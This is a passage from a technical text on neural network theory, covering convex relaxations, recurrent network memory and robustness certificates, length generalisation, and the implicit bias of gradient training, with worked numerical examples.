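More precise methods than interval analysis keep track of some of the relations between units by enclosing the possible values in a convex set that need not be a box. These methods, along with interval analysis, the simplest of them, are called *convex relaxations*. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions can be expressed by ReLU networks that each relaxation analyzes exactly. For every piecewise linear function of one variable that only rises or only falls, some ReLU network makes even interval analysis exact, but for convex functions such as $|x|$, no ReLU network does. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that relaxations that treat several units together cannot be exact for all networks either. They can become exact if one adds a moderate number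 of well-chosen ReLU units to the network or splits the input region into convex pieces.

Splitting also fixes the failed certificate for the two-unit network. With changes of up to 0.6, the second input ranges from 0.4 to 1.6. We can cut this range at 1.0 and run interval analysis on each half. In the lower half, the second unit stays at zero and the output is at least $2.2-2=0.2$. In the upper half, the first unit is at least 2.8 and the second is at most 0.2, so the output is at least $2.8-0.6-2=0.2$. Two boxes are enough here, but halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

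## Recurrent networks: approximation, memory and perturbations over time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Starting from $h_0=0$, it repeats the update

$$h_{t+1}=\sigma(Wh_t+Ux_t+b),$$

and a further linear map turns the hidden state into an output. The parameters are the same at every step, so one network handles sequences of any length. Written out in full, it is a feedforward network with one layer per item, in which all the layers share their parameters. The new difficulty is time. An error or a small change at one step passes through every later step, and may grow or die out on the way.

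### What recurrent networks can represent

The approximation theorems for recurrent networks concern dynamical systems, which are rules for how a state changes over time. Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, considered systems $x'=F(x)$ with no outside input, where $F$ is continuously differentiable and the state stays in a bounded closed region from time 0 to a finite time $T$. They proved that a continuous-time recurrent network can follow the system's trajectories to within any tolerance. The main step replaces $F$ by a feedforward approximation that is within $\eta$ of it everywhere in the region. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $F$, the two trajectories then differ at time $t$ by at most

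$$\frac{\eta}{L}\big(e^{Lt}-1\big).$$

With $L=1$, this bound guarantees a trajectory error below 0.01 up to time 10 if $\eta$ is about $5\times10^{-7}$, and up to time 20 if $\eta$ is about $2\times10^{-11}$.

Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, treated discrete time and allowed inputs. They approximated a system $s_{t+1}=g(s_t,x_t)$ with output $y_t=h(s_t)$, again over finitely many steps and in a bounded closed region. A feedforward network $V\sigma(Ws+Ux+b)$ approximates $g$, but the recurrent update has no outer matrix $V$. They therefore carried the hidden units $s'$ forward instead of the state $s=Vs'$, which merges $V$ and $W$ into a single recurrent matrix $WV$. The theorem is stated for $g$ that may have jumps, but the proof works only for continuous $g$.

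Both theorems hold only up to a finite time because errors can accumulate. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by at most $q$ and adds an error of $\eta$. After $k$ steps the total error is at most $\eta(1+q+\dots+q^{k-1})$. For $q=0.9$ this never exceeds $10\eta$, but for $q=1.1$ it can reach about $138{,}000\,\eta$ after 100 steps. Stability is therefore a natural condition for a theorem without a time limit. *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets* (Hanson and Raginsky, 2020) proves such a theorem for systems that are stable in a suitable sense.

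Other theorems treat the network as a computer. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *Some Recent Results on Computing With "Neural Nets"*, summarised their proof that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each unit's activation is linear between two cut-off points and constant outside them, and about 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. The simulation can run for any length of time, and the hidden state needs unlimited precision because it stores the contents of the machine's tape. If the units output only the sign of their input, the networks can do no more than finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. The same is true of any network on a real computer, since $m$ units with $p$ bits each have at most $2^{mp}$ joint states.

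A simplified version of their encoding shows why the precision matters. We can store a string of bits as a number in base 4, using the digit 3 for a 1 and 1 for a 0. The string 101 becomes $\tfrac34+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac3{64}\approx0.859$. The first bit is easy to read even with a little noise, because no stored number lies between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$. But to remove that bit, we multiply by 4 and subtract the digit, which also multiplies any error by 4. After ten removals, an error of one millionth has grown to about 1, so a tiny change to the state can corrupt all the bits deep in the string.

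### Backpropagation through time

Training a recurrent network means running backpropagation on the written-out version. Let $D_t$ be the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at step $t$. By the chain rule, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the previous one, called the Jacobian, is

$$J_t=\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}=D_tW.$$

Suppose the loss depends on the final state $h_T$, and write $g_t$ for its gradient with respect to $h_t$. Then $g_t=J_t^\top g_{t+1}$, and repeating this back from the end gives

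$$g_t=(J_{T-1}J_{T-2}\cdots J_t)^\top g_T,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}D_t\,g_{t+1}h_t^\top.$$

The sum appears because $W$ acts at every step. An early step's contribution is multiplied by a long product of Jacobians, which tends to be either tiny or huge. With one linear unit, every Jacobian is the recurrent weight $w$, so the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003 when $w = 0.9$ and about 13,800 when $w = 1.1$. The two cases are called the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

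If the network $h_{t+1}=wh_t+x_t$ reads a 1 followed by 100 zeros, its final state is $w^{100}$. The target state is 1, so $w=1$ gives the right answer. The derivative of the squared error is $2(w^{100}-1)\cdot100w^{99}$, which is about $-0.006$ at $w=0.9$ and about $3.5\times10^{10}$ at $w=1.1$. With a step size of 0.01, one step of gradient descent from $w=0.9$ moves the weight by only 0.00006, while one step from $w=1.1$ overshoots the target by about 350 million.

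With many units, the gradient must vanish if $W$ multiplies the length of every vector by at most some $q<1$ and the activation's slope is at most 1, as it is for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). If $W$ lengthens some vectors, the gradient can explode, but it may not, because units on the flat part of their activation have slopes near zero.

### The curse of memory

Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, made the difficulty of long memory precise for linear networks in continuous time. Their target is a weighted sum of past inputs,

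$$y_t=\int_0^\infty \rho(s)\,x_{t-s}\,ds,$$

where the memory function $\rho(s)$ is the weight on the input from $s$ units of time ago. A linear recurrent network computes an integral of the same form, with $c^\top e^{Ws}U$ in place of $\rho(s)$. If the network is stable, that expression decays exponentially. Approximating the target therefore means approximating $\rho$ by combinations of decaying exponentials, and Li and colleagues proved that this is possible to any accuracy, uniformly over all time, whenever $\rho$ is integrable.

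The width needed depends on how fast $\rho$ decays. For smooth targets with exponentially decaying memory, the error falls as a power of the width. For a memory that decays only like $s^{-(1+\omega)}$, Li and colleagues cut $\rho$ off at a late time and approximate the rest. A width of order $\omega\,\eta^{-1/\omega}$ is then enough for error $\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$, ignoring constants, this is 10 units for $\omega=1$, 50 for $\omega=0.5$ and a billion for $\omega=0.1$. This growth is half of what they call the curse of memory. The estimate is only an upper bound on the width needed, and they leave open whether any network needs so many units.

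The other half concerns training, and here the theorem is a true lower bound. Suppose the target has a short-term part, which the network already fits, and a bump in $\rho$ at a delay of $1/\omega$. The loss stays large until the network learns the bump. But the gradient multiplies the mismatch at delay $s$ by a factor that decays exponentially in $s$, so the bump barely affects the gradient. With white-noise inputs, a diagonal $W$ and infinitely small gradient steps, the time before the loss changes noticeably is at least of order $\omega^2e^{c/\omega}$ for some constant $c>0$. If $c=1$, moving the bump from a delay of 10 to a delay of 20 multiplies this bound by about 5,500. Li and colleagues saw similar plateaus when they trained a nonlinear network with a standard optimiser.

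State-space models, a newer family, make the recurrence linear and put the nonlinear activations between layers, which allows much faster training on long sequences. Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, proved that five such layers can approximate any bounded, continuous map between sequences whose outputs depend only on past inputs. In their first construction, the width grows in proportion to the sequence length. Their second, for maps that do not change over time, has no explicit dependence on length.

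Wang and Xue also proved that a stable state-space model with Lipschitz activations has exponentially decaying memory, however many layers it has. They define memory for a nonlinear model by switching on a constant input and measuring how fast the output is still changing after time $t$. The decay can still be slow enough not to matter. A recurrent weight of 0.9 halves a signal in about 7 steps, whereas a weight of 0.9999 takes about 6,900.

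### Perturbing an early input

Now change one input $x_s$ by a small $\delta$ and follow the change forward. To first order, the final state moves by

$$J_{T-1}J_{T-2}\cdots J_{s+1}\,D_sU\delta.$$

A small change $\delta$ to the input at step $s$ affects the final state at step $T$ through the same product of Jacobians that backpropagation uses, applied in the opposite order. If each step multiplies differences between states by at most $q<1$ and the activation's slope is at most 1, the final state changes by at most $q^{\,T-s-1}\|U\|\|\delta\|$, where $U$ is the input weight matrix. Even if an attacker changes every input by up to $\varepsilon$, the final state moves by at most $\|U\|\varepsilon/(1-q)$, whatever the length of the sequence. The same inequality limits memory, because two long sequences that differ only in their first item end in almost the same state.

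It is tempting to conclude that contracting networks are robust but forgetful. Whether their answers are robust depends on where the relevant information is. Let the one-unit network $h_{t+1}=wh_t+x_t$ read 101 numbers and answer with the sign of its final state. One number is 1 or $-1$ and its sign is the label, while the others are zero. If an attacker can change every number by up to $\varepsilon$, the answer is safe as long as $\varepsilon$ is below the weight on the informative number divided by the sum of all the weights. The largest safe radii are approximately:

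| Recurrent weight | Label in the first number | Label in the last number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000003 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.000007 |

The contracting network is very fragile when the label comes first, because its final state retains almost nothing of the label and tiny changes to recent numbers outweigh it. The expanding network is fragile when the label comes last, because it amplifies tiny changes to early numbers until they outweigh the label.

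Gated networks can escape this dilemma in part. The most common one, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, has a cell state with the update

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\tilde c_t$ is the proposed new content, and the forget gate $f_t$ and input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. With the gates held fixed, the derivative of the last cell state with respect to an early one is the product of the forget gates. A gate of 0.999 retains 90% of the content over 100 steps, and the input gate can meanwhile shut out new material. Suppose the input gate is 1 for the first number in the example and 0.001 for the others. If we treat the new content as equal to the input, the safe radius for a label in the first number is then about 0.9, compared with 0.01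 for the ungated network with perfect memory.

This calculation shows what gates make possible but not what training finds, and an attacker can also target the gates themselves. A forget gate has a value of 0.999 when its weighted sum is about 6.9. A perturbation that lowers the sum to zero reduces the gate to 0.5, which erases half the memory in one step. If the items to keep differ only slightly from the items to ignore, the gate needs large weights to distinguish them, and a similarly small perturbation can flip it. Gating also cannot separate memory from sensitivity along a single direction, because if the final state retains a certain change to the first item, an attacker who makes that change also affects the final state. A gated network can still retain the changes that matter for the label and suppress the rest.

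### Robustness certificates for recurrent networks

Robustness is harder to prove over many time steps because the looseness of each bound carries into the next step. For example, a matrix that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.9 makes every perturbation die out when applied repeatedly. Interval analysis encloses the state in a box with sides parallel to the axes. At each step it must enclose the rotated box in a new one, which multiplies the width by about 1.27. After 50 steps the box is about 170,000 times as wide as at the start, while the true deviation has shrunk to less than 1% of the original half-width.

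Verifiers for recurrent networks therefore usually bound each unit by linear functions of earlier ones. This handles the rotation exactly but still loses precision at every activation. LSTMs add products of two varying quantities, such as a gate times a tanh, so the verifier has to enclose a curved surface between two planes. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the verifier Prover, which chooses each plane separately, and applied it to an LSTM that recognises spoken commands. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the two planes together so that the volume between them is small.

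This raised the certified share of handwritten digits from 45% to 83% for a one-layer LSTM with 32 hidden units that received each digit as four frames, when every input value could change by 0.012. With seven frames, the certified share fell to 53%, compared with 14% for Prover. The gain was much smaller on a larger speech data set with 35 commands, where Lin and colleagues certified 46% of examples at a noise level of $-100$ decibels and Prover certified 44%. At $-80$ decibels, both methods certified 3%.

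Splitting the problem into cases helps here as it does for feedforward networks. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, pick influential hidden units whose possible inputs include both positive and negative values, and verify the two cases separately. They tested this on small photographs reshaped into sequences, raising the radius until the basic method first failed. For tanh networks with 64 hidden units, splitting recovered the certificate for 30 of 50 examples at length 8 but only 4 of 50 at length 32. This decline may reflect looser bounds rather than more fragile networks.

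### Sequences longer than those in training

Using a network on sequences longer than any in its training data is a distribution shift, and usually a covariate shift, since the right answer for any given sequence stays the same. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) counts a model as successful only if, after training on problems up to some finite complexity, it has low error on problems of every greater complexity. It shows that state-space models that can use external tools can meet this standard if the training data are carefully constructed.

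Without such help, the training data may leave behaviour at greater lengths completely undetermined. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) proves this for linear recurrent networks that predict the next item. The prediction is a weighted sum of past items, and the weight on the item $i$ steps back is $M_i=CW^iU$, where $C$ is the output matrix. If the training sequences provide at most $T$ past items for any prediction, the training loss depends only on $M_0,\dots,M_{T-1}$. When the hidden state is large enough to store all those items and the data are varied enough, every network with the lowest possible training loss has the same first $T$ weights, but $W$ can have any eigenvalues.

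Suppose $T=2$ and the best weights are $M_0=1$ and $M_1=0.5$. One network with these weights has $M_i=0.5^i$. Another has two hidden units with recurrent weights 2 and 0, input weights of 1, and output weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Its first two weights are the same, but the next ones are 1, 2, 4 and so on. At $i=10$ the first network's weight is about 0.001 and the second's is 256. The two networks are equally robust on sequences of length 2. On a sequence of length 11, if an attacker can change each item by up to $\varepsilon$, the first network's prediction moves by less than $2\varepsilon$ and the second's by up to $512.5\,\varepsilon$. A robustness certificate at the training length therefore gives no guarantee for longer sequences.

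The step size can affect which solution training reaches, and therefore how well a network handles sequences longer than those it was trained on. Kamber and Parhi trained linear networks on sequences from a simulated system until the loss was within about $10^{-7}$ of its minimum, then tested them on sequences of 10,000 items. Networks trained with either of two small step sizes stayed close to the best possible predictor. All those trained with step sizes large enough to bring gradient descent to the edge of instability did worse beyond the training length, and in some the error grew without limit. This counts against the idea, which they attribute to Ruiz and Gu, that recurrent models fail on long sequences simply because the hidden states that arise there never occurred during training. The failure may still occur in those states, but whether the network does badly in them depends on the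 solution that training reaches.

Tests on larger models give mixed results. Kamber and Parhi found that three generations of Mamba, a state-space model for text, made substantially worse predictions beyond their training length of 2,048 tokens. However, *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) reports that a state-space model trained on simulated trajectories of length 30 remained fairly accurate up to length 50, while the error of GPT-2, a transformer, clearly rose. This second test is much easier because the sequences are less than twice the training length and come from the same kind of simple linear system.

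*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that a model cannot solve if it forgets earlier swaps. Five people hold balls of different colours, pairs of them swap, and the model has to report who holds what at the end. The model was a transformer that applies one block repeatedly, once for each swap, so its recurrence runs over rounds of computation rather than over items in the input. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, it got every ball right in 100% of new examples of those lengths, 90.6% of examples with 11 to 19 swaps, and 4.6% with 20 to 40. A larger version reached 35.1% in the last range, but even the best models were near chance at 40 to 80 swaps. Accuracy also depended on how the swaps were encoded. When each swap was a phrase of several tokens with absolute position labels, accuracy was still 100% at the training lengths but 0.3%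 at 11 to 19 swaps.

Independent mistakes at a constant rate per swap cannot explain this collapse, because 90.6% accuracy at about 15 swaps would then imply roughly 82% at 30. The procedure the model learned must therefore break down on longer sequences. The balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton can solve the task at any length. Siegelmann (1996) notes that researchers have known since 1943 that recurrent networks of threshold units can simulate such automata. A recurrent network that never fails at this task therefore exists, and the remaining problem is to find it through training.

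## What optimisation theory proves about gradient training

Theorems about gradient training show when it drives the training loss to zero and, in some cases, which of the many low-loss networks it approaches. For a linear model without an offset, gradient descent approaches the classifier whose boundary is farthest from the training points. For nonlinear networks, the theorems constrain the size of the parameters, but a network with small parameters can still put its boundary close to the data.

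### Backpropagation and the input gradient

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output backwards. Let unit $j$ of a two-layer network compute $z_j=w_j\cdot x+b_j$, so that $f(x)=c+\sum_j a_j\max(0,z_j)$, and let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The derivative with respect to $z_j$ is then $e_j=e\,a_j$ if the unit is active and zero if it is not, and the rest follows:

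$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}=e,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j}=e\max(0,z_j),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j}=e_j\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j}=e_j.$$

The two-unit network from earlier is $\max(0,2x_1+x_2-1)-3\max(0,-x_1+x_2)-2$. At the input $(1,2)$, its units compute 3 and 1, so the output is $3-3-2=-2$. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 9, and its derivative with respect to the output is $e=2(-2-1)=-6$. The outgoing weights have derivatives $-18$ and $-6$. One layer back, $e_1=-6\cdot1=-6$ and $e_2=-6\cdot(-3)=18$, so the incoming weights have derivatives $-6\,(1,2)=(-6,-12)$ and $18\,(1,2)=(18,36)$.

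One more application of the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=\sum_j e_j\,w_j=-6\,(2,1)+18\,(-1,1)=(-30,\,12).$$

Training doesn't need this gradient, but an attacker can use it to find that lowering the first input and raising the second increases the error. Changing each by 0.1, to $(0.9,\,2.1)$, changes the output from $-2$ to $-2.7$ and raises the error from 9 to 13.7.

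The input gradient takes almost no extra computation, because backpropagation has already computed every $e_j$. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, one forward and one backward pass give the best direction of change for all 784 pixels at once, whereas testing the pixels one at a time would take 784 extra runs of the network. The inner search in adversarial training repeats this calculation several times. If gradient descent can train a network, then anyone who has its parameters can also use little computation to search for perturbations that make it fail.

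### Step sizes and convergence

A gradient describes the error accurately only near the current weights, so the step size matters. In the example above, a step with $\eta=0.001$ lowers the error from 9 to about 6.6. With $\eta=0.01$, the output jumps from $-2$ to about 2.02, well past the target of 1.

The exact limit is easy to find for a quadratic loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ with curvature $\lambda$. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so each step gives

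$$\theta_{k+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_k.$$

The parameter converges to the minimum if $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$, so the step size $\eta$ must be positive and less than $2/\lambda$. For curvature $\lambda=10$, the limit is 0.2. A step size of 0.19 multiplies $\theta$ by $-0.9$ each time, so it alternates between sides of the minimum as it converges. A step size of 0.21 multiplies it by $-1.1$, so it diverges. With many parameters, the steepest direction limits the step size, which can make convergence slow along flatter directions. If a second direction has curvature 0.01, a step size of 0.19 takes about 365 steps to halve the distance along it.

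Network losses are not convex, and for them the general theorem is much weaker. Suppose that the gradient of $\hat R$ changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Then each step satisfies

$$\hat R(\theta_{k+1})\;\le\;\hat R(\theta_k)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla\hat R(\theta_k)\|^2.$$

If $\eta<2/\beta$, the loss never rises, and each step lowers it by at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared gradient norm. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the squared gradient norms have a finite sum, so the gradient tends to zero. With $\eta=1/\beta$, the smallest squared gradient norm in the first $K$ steps is at most $2\beta\hat R(\theta_0)/K$.

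A zero gradient does not imply a low loss. For example, the network $f(x)=a\,w\,x$ with one training example, $x=y=1$, has squared error $(aw-1)^2$. At $a=w=0$ the gradient is zero but the error is 1, while $a=w=1$ gives zero error. ReLU networks also violate the smoothness assumption, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on. Proving that training reaches zero loss requires further structure in the model or the data.

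### Very wide networks

Great width supplies such structure. Near its starting parameters $\theta_0$, a network is approximately linear in its parameters:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. It is the inner product of two parameter gradients, $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$. Let $u$ list the network's outputs on the $n$ training inputs, and use the average squared error. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives

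$$\frac{d(u-y)}{dt}=-\frac2n\,K\,(u-y),$$

where $K$ is now the $n\times n$ table of kernel values. If its smallest eigenvalue is $\kappa>0$, the errors shrink at least as fast as $e^{-2\kappa t/n}$ and the training loss goes to zero. This requires $n$ linearly independent gradients, so the network needs at least as many parameters as training examples.

The approximation has to hold throughout training, and width makes this possible. Suppose a network has $m$ units whose summed output is divided by $\sqrt m$, with outgoing weights of 1 or $-1$ and an input of length 1. If half the units are active, gradient descent can change the output by 1 while moving each active unit's weights by only $2/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 units this is 0.02, compared with starting weights of about 1. Such small moves switch hardly any units on or off, so the kernel stays nearly the same.

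Wide networks need not behave this way in practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network in this "lazy" regime never adapts its hidden units to the data, and that the theory often overestimates how many examples real networks need. Dividing the output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ forces the weights to move further and gives a "rich" regime in which the units do adapt. In an experiment the paper reproduces, a network of 200 units learns to imitate one with three. When the output is scaled down, the 200 weight vectors grow and cluster around the directions of the smaller network's three weight vectors. When it is scaled up, they barely move, even though the loss falls.

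Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, trained a two-layer network with 10,000 units on simple synthetic data. The network's predictions kept changing after it had classified every point correctly, and ended up far from those of the corresponding kernel model. So the kernel does not always describe the trained network, even when the network is wide. However, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to the lazy regime.

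The convergence theorem has the same limitation for robustness as the average losses in earlier sections. It controls the outputs only at the $n$ training inputs, but the response to a perturbation depends on how fast $K(x,x_i)$ changes as $x$ moves away from those inputs.

### The edge of stability

The general convergence theorem assumes a step size below $2/\beta$, but real training often violates this assumption. Simon and colleagues describe experiments by Jeremy Cohen and others, who trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent on the full training set, using a fixed step size $\eta$. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of parameter space, rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or just above that value. With a step size of 0.02, for example, the sharpness would settle near 100. This threshold is called the edge of stability.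 On a quadratic loss, training would diverge if the sharpness exceeded it.

A loss with two parameters shows why training can survive curvature above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 z y^2$, so that $z$ is the curvature in the direction of $y$. One step of gradient descent multiplies $y$ by $1-\eta z$ and lowers $z$ by $\eta y^2/2$. If $z$ exceeds $2/\eta$, then $y$ changes sign at each step and grows in size. But a larger $y$ also lowers $z$ faster, until $z$ drops below $2/\eta$ and the oscillation shrinks. Alex Damian and others generalised this account, showing how the third derivatives of the loss turn oscillation into movement towards flatter regions. Cohen and others later modelled the smoothed path as gradient flow with a penalty on curvature.

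The step size therefore affects which network results from training, as it did for Kamber and Parhi's recurrent networks. However, sharpness measures the effect of changing the parameters, so a flat minimum does not by itself limit how steeply the output changes with the input.

### Implicit bias in linear models

An overparameterised network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach particular solutions among them. The simplest case is a linear model $w\cdot x$ with squared error. Every gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so if gradient descent starts from $w=0$, $w$ remains a weighted sum of those inputs. It converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit the data.

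Classification usually uses a loss such as $e^{-q}$ or $\log(1+e^{-q})$, where $q=y\,w\cdot x$ is the score margin. These losses never reach zero, so the weights grow forever and the question is which direction they take. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered it for data that some linear classifier $w_*$ gets entirely right. With a small enough step size and any starting point,

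$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$.

The proof first shows that the weights must diverge. At any finite $w$, a small step in the direction $w_*$ raises every score and lowers the loss, so the gradient is not zero. But by the general theorem, the gradient tends to zero, which is possible only if the weights and every score go to infinity.

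The examples with the lowest score eventually determine the direction of $w$. Under the loss $e^{-q}$, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-q}$, so an example with a score of 10 has about 7 times the influence of one with a score of 12. When the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 100 and 120 and the ratio is about 500 million. In the limit, $w$ points along a sum of the lowest-scoring examples, each multiplied by a nonnegative coefficient. Because the minimisation problem is convex, this condition identifies $\hat w$.

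For a linear classifier, this solution is the most robust. The Euclidean distance from $x_i$ to the boundary is $y_i\,w\cdot x_i/\|w\|$, so minimising $\|w\|$ while keeping every score at least 1 maximises the smallest distance, which is then $1/\|\hat w\|$.

Gradient descent can thus repair the fragile classifier $0.01x_1+x_2$ from earlier. Suppose the training points are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and gradient flow starts from this classifier with the loss $e^{-q}$. The data have no vertical component, so the second weight stays at 1, while the first becomes $\log(e^{0.01}+t)$. By $t=100$ the first weight is about 4.6, and the distance from $(1,0)$ to the boundary has risen from 0.01 to 0.98, close to the maximum possible distance of 1.

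The direction generally converges slowly, with an error that typically falls like $1/\log t$ in the number of steps $t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only halves the error, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why continuing to train can help long after the training loss has become tiny.

### Implicit bias in nonlinear networks

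The main theorems for nonlinear networks require homogeneity, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^k$ for some fixed $k$. A ReLU network with $k$ layers and no offsets has this property. Offsets in the first layer preserve homogeneity, since they act as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. The theorems use the normalised margin, $\min_i y_if(x_i;\theta)/\|\theta\|^k$, to compare score margins at a fixed parameter norm.

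Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow from the moment when the total loss $S=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$ falls below 1, at which point the network classifies every training example correctly. They proved that a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/S)}{\|\theta\|^k},$$

never decreases from then on. Write $r=\|\theta\|$. Homogeneity implies $\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta q_i=k\,q_i$, so the norm grows according to

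$$r\,\frac{dr}{dt}=k\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\;\ge\;k\,S\log\frac1S.$$

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the parameters, which is at least $(dr/dt)^2$. Putting the two facts together,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1S=\frac{-dS/dt}{S\log(1/S)}\;\ge\;\frac{k\,(dr/dt)^2}{r\,dr/dt}=k\,\frac{d}{dt}\log r,$$

which says that $\log\tilde\gamma$ does not fall. The inequality is strict whenever the parameters change direction, so every turn they make increases the smoothed margin.

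Lyu and Li also showed that any direction the parameters approach belongs to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Ji and Telgarsky proved that the parameters converge to a single direction, which had remained in doubt. They showed that the path of $\theta/\|\theta\|$ has finite length for networks of any width built from the usual homogeneous layers.

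"Stationary" here means the point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which require the parameters to be a sum of the gradients $y_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$ with nonnegative weights, and allow positive weights only for examples with a score of exactly 1. Like a zero gradient, this is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient when the problem is not convex. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow reaches a global optimum for fully connected linear networks. For two-layer ReLU networks, they found data for which gradient flow from a random start has a positive probability of ending at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

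This can happen because a unit that is inactive on every training point receives no gradient. Suppose the points $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$ both have a positive label, and one of two units starts out inactive on both. The other unit then has to fit both points alone, using the direction $(0,1)$, which needs a squared parameter norm of 8. With one unit for each point, about 3.9 would be enough.

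### A small parameter norm is not a large input distance

Even the global optimum may be less robust than necessary. Consider a network with one input, a positive example at $x=1$ and a negative one at $x=-99$. The two-layer ReLU network of smallest norm that gives both a score margin of 1 is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\max(0,\,x+1)-\tfrac1{9802}\max(0,\,1-99x).$$

A ReLU unit fits an example at $x$ with the smallest parameter norm when its weight and offset are proportional to $(x,1)$. Here, each example's unit outputs zero at the other example. The output of the resulting network crosses zero at $x=-0.98$, so the positive example stays correctly classified only under perturbations smaller than 1.98. A boundary halfway between the examples would allow perturbations of up to 50 for both. The function $(x+49)/50$ has that boundary, but as a two-unit ReLU network it has a squared parameter norm of 3.92,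 compared with 1.43 for the first network.

The offset is the main cause in this case. A linear model with an offset would put the boundary at $-1$ because, as Soudry and colleagues note, gradient descent then keeps both the offset and the weights small. But the way the parameters enter the function can have a similar effect without any offsets. Suppose the positive example has a first input of 1 and a hundred further inputs of 0.2, and the negative example has the same inputs with opposite signs. An ordinary linear model ends with weights proportional to the positive example, which puts the boundary at a Euclidean distance of 2.24 from each example, the largest possible.

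In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a product of two parameters, $v_i=a_iw_i$. The network can represent exactly the same functions as before. The smallest value of $a_i^2+w_i^2$ for a given product is $2|v_i|$, so minimising the parameter norm minimises the sum of the $|v_i|$. The solution with the smallest sum puts all the weight on the first input, which reduces the distance to 1.

A small parameter norm provides some protection. The Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is at most $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, so a score margin of 1 guarantees a safe radius of $2/\|\theta\|^2$. In the one-input example, the guaranteed radius is 1.39. Each extra training example adds a constraint, however, so the smallest possible norm never falls, and the guaranteed radius shrinks whenever that norm rises. On some data sets, training also provably reaches a network far more fragile than necessary.

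Lyu and Li measured how the two kinds of margin grow together. They trained a convolutional network without offsets on handwritten digits, raising the step size as the loss fell. Between epochs 38 and 10,000 (passes through the training data), the training loss fell from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-882}$ and the normalised score margin grew about 21-fold. Test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. Robust accuracy, measured with a strong Euclidean attack, rose noticeably on both training and test images. But over the last 9,000 epochs the normalised margin more than doubled, while robust accuracy at some radii improved little or not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's Lipschitz constant was also changing.

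### Adam, Muon and other norms

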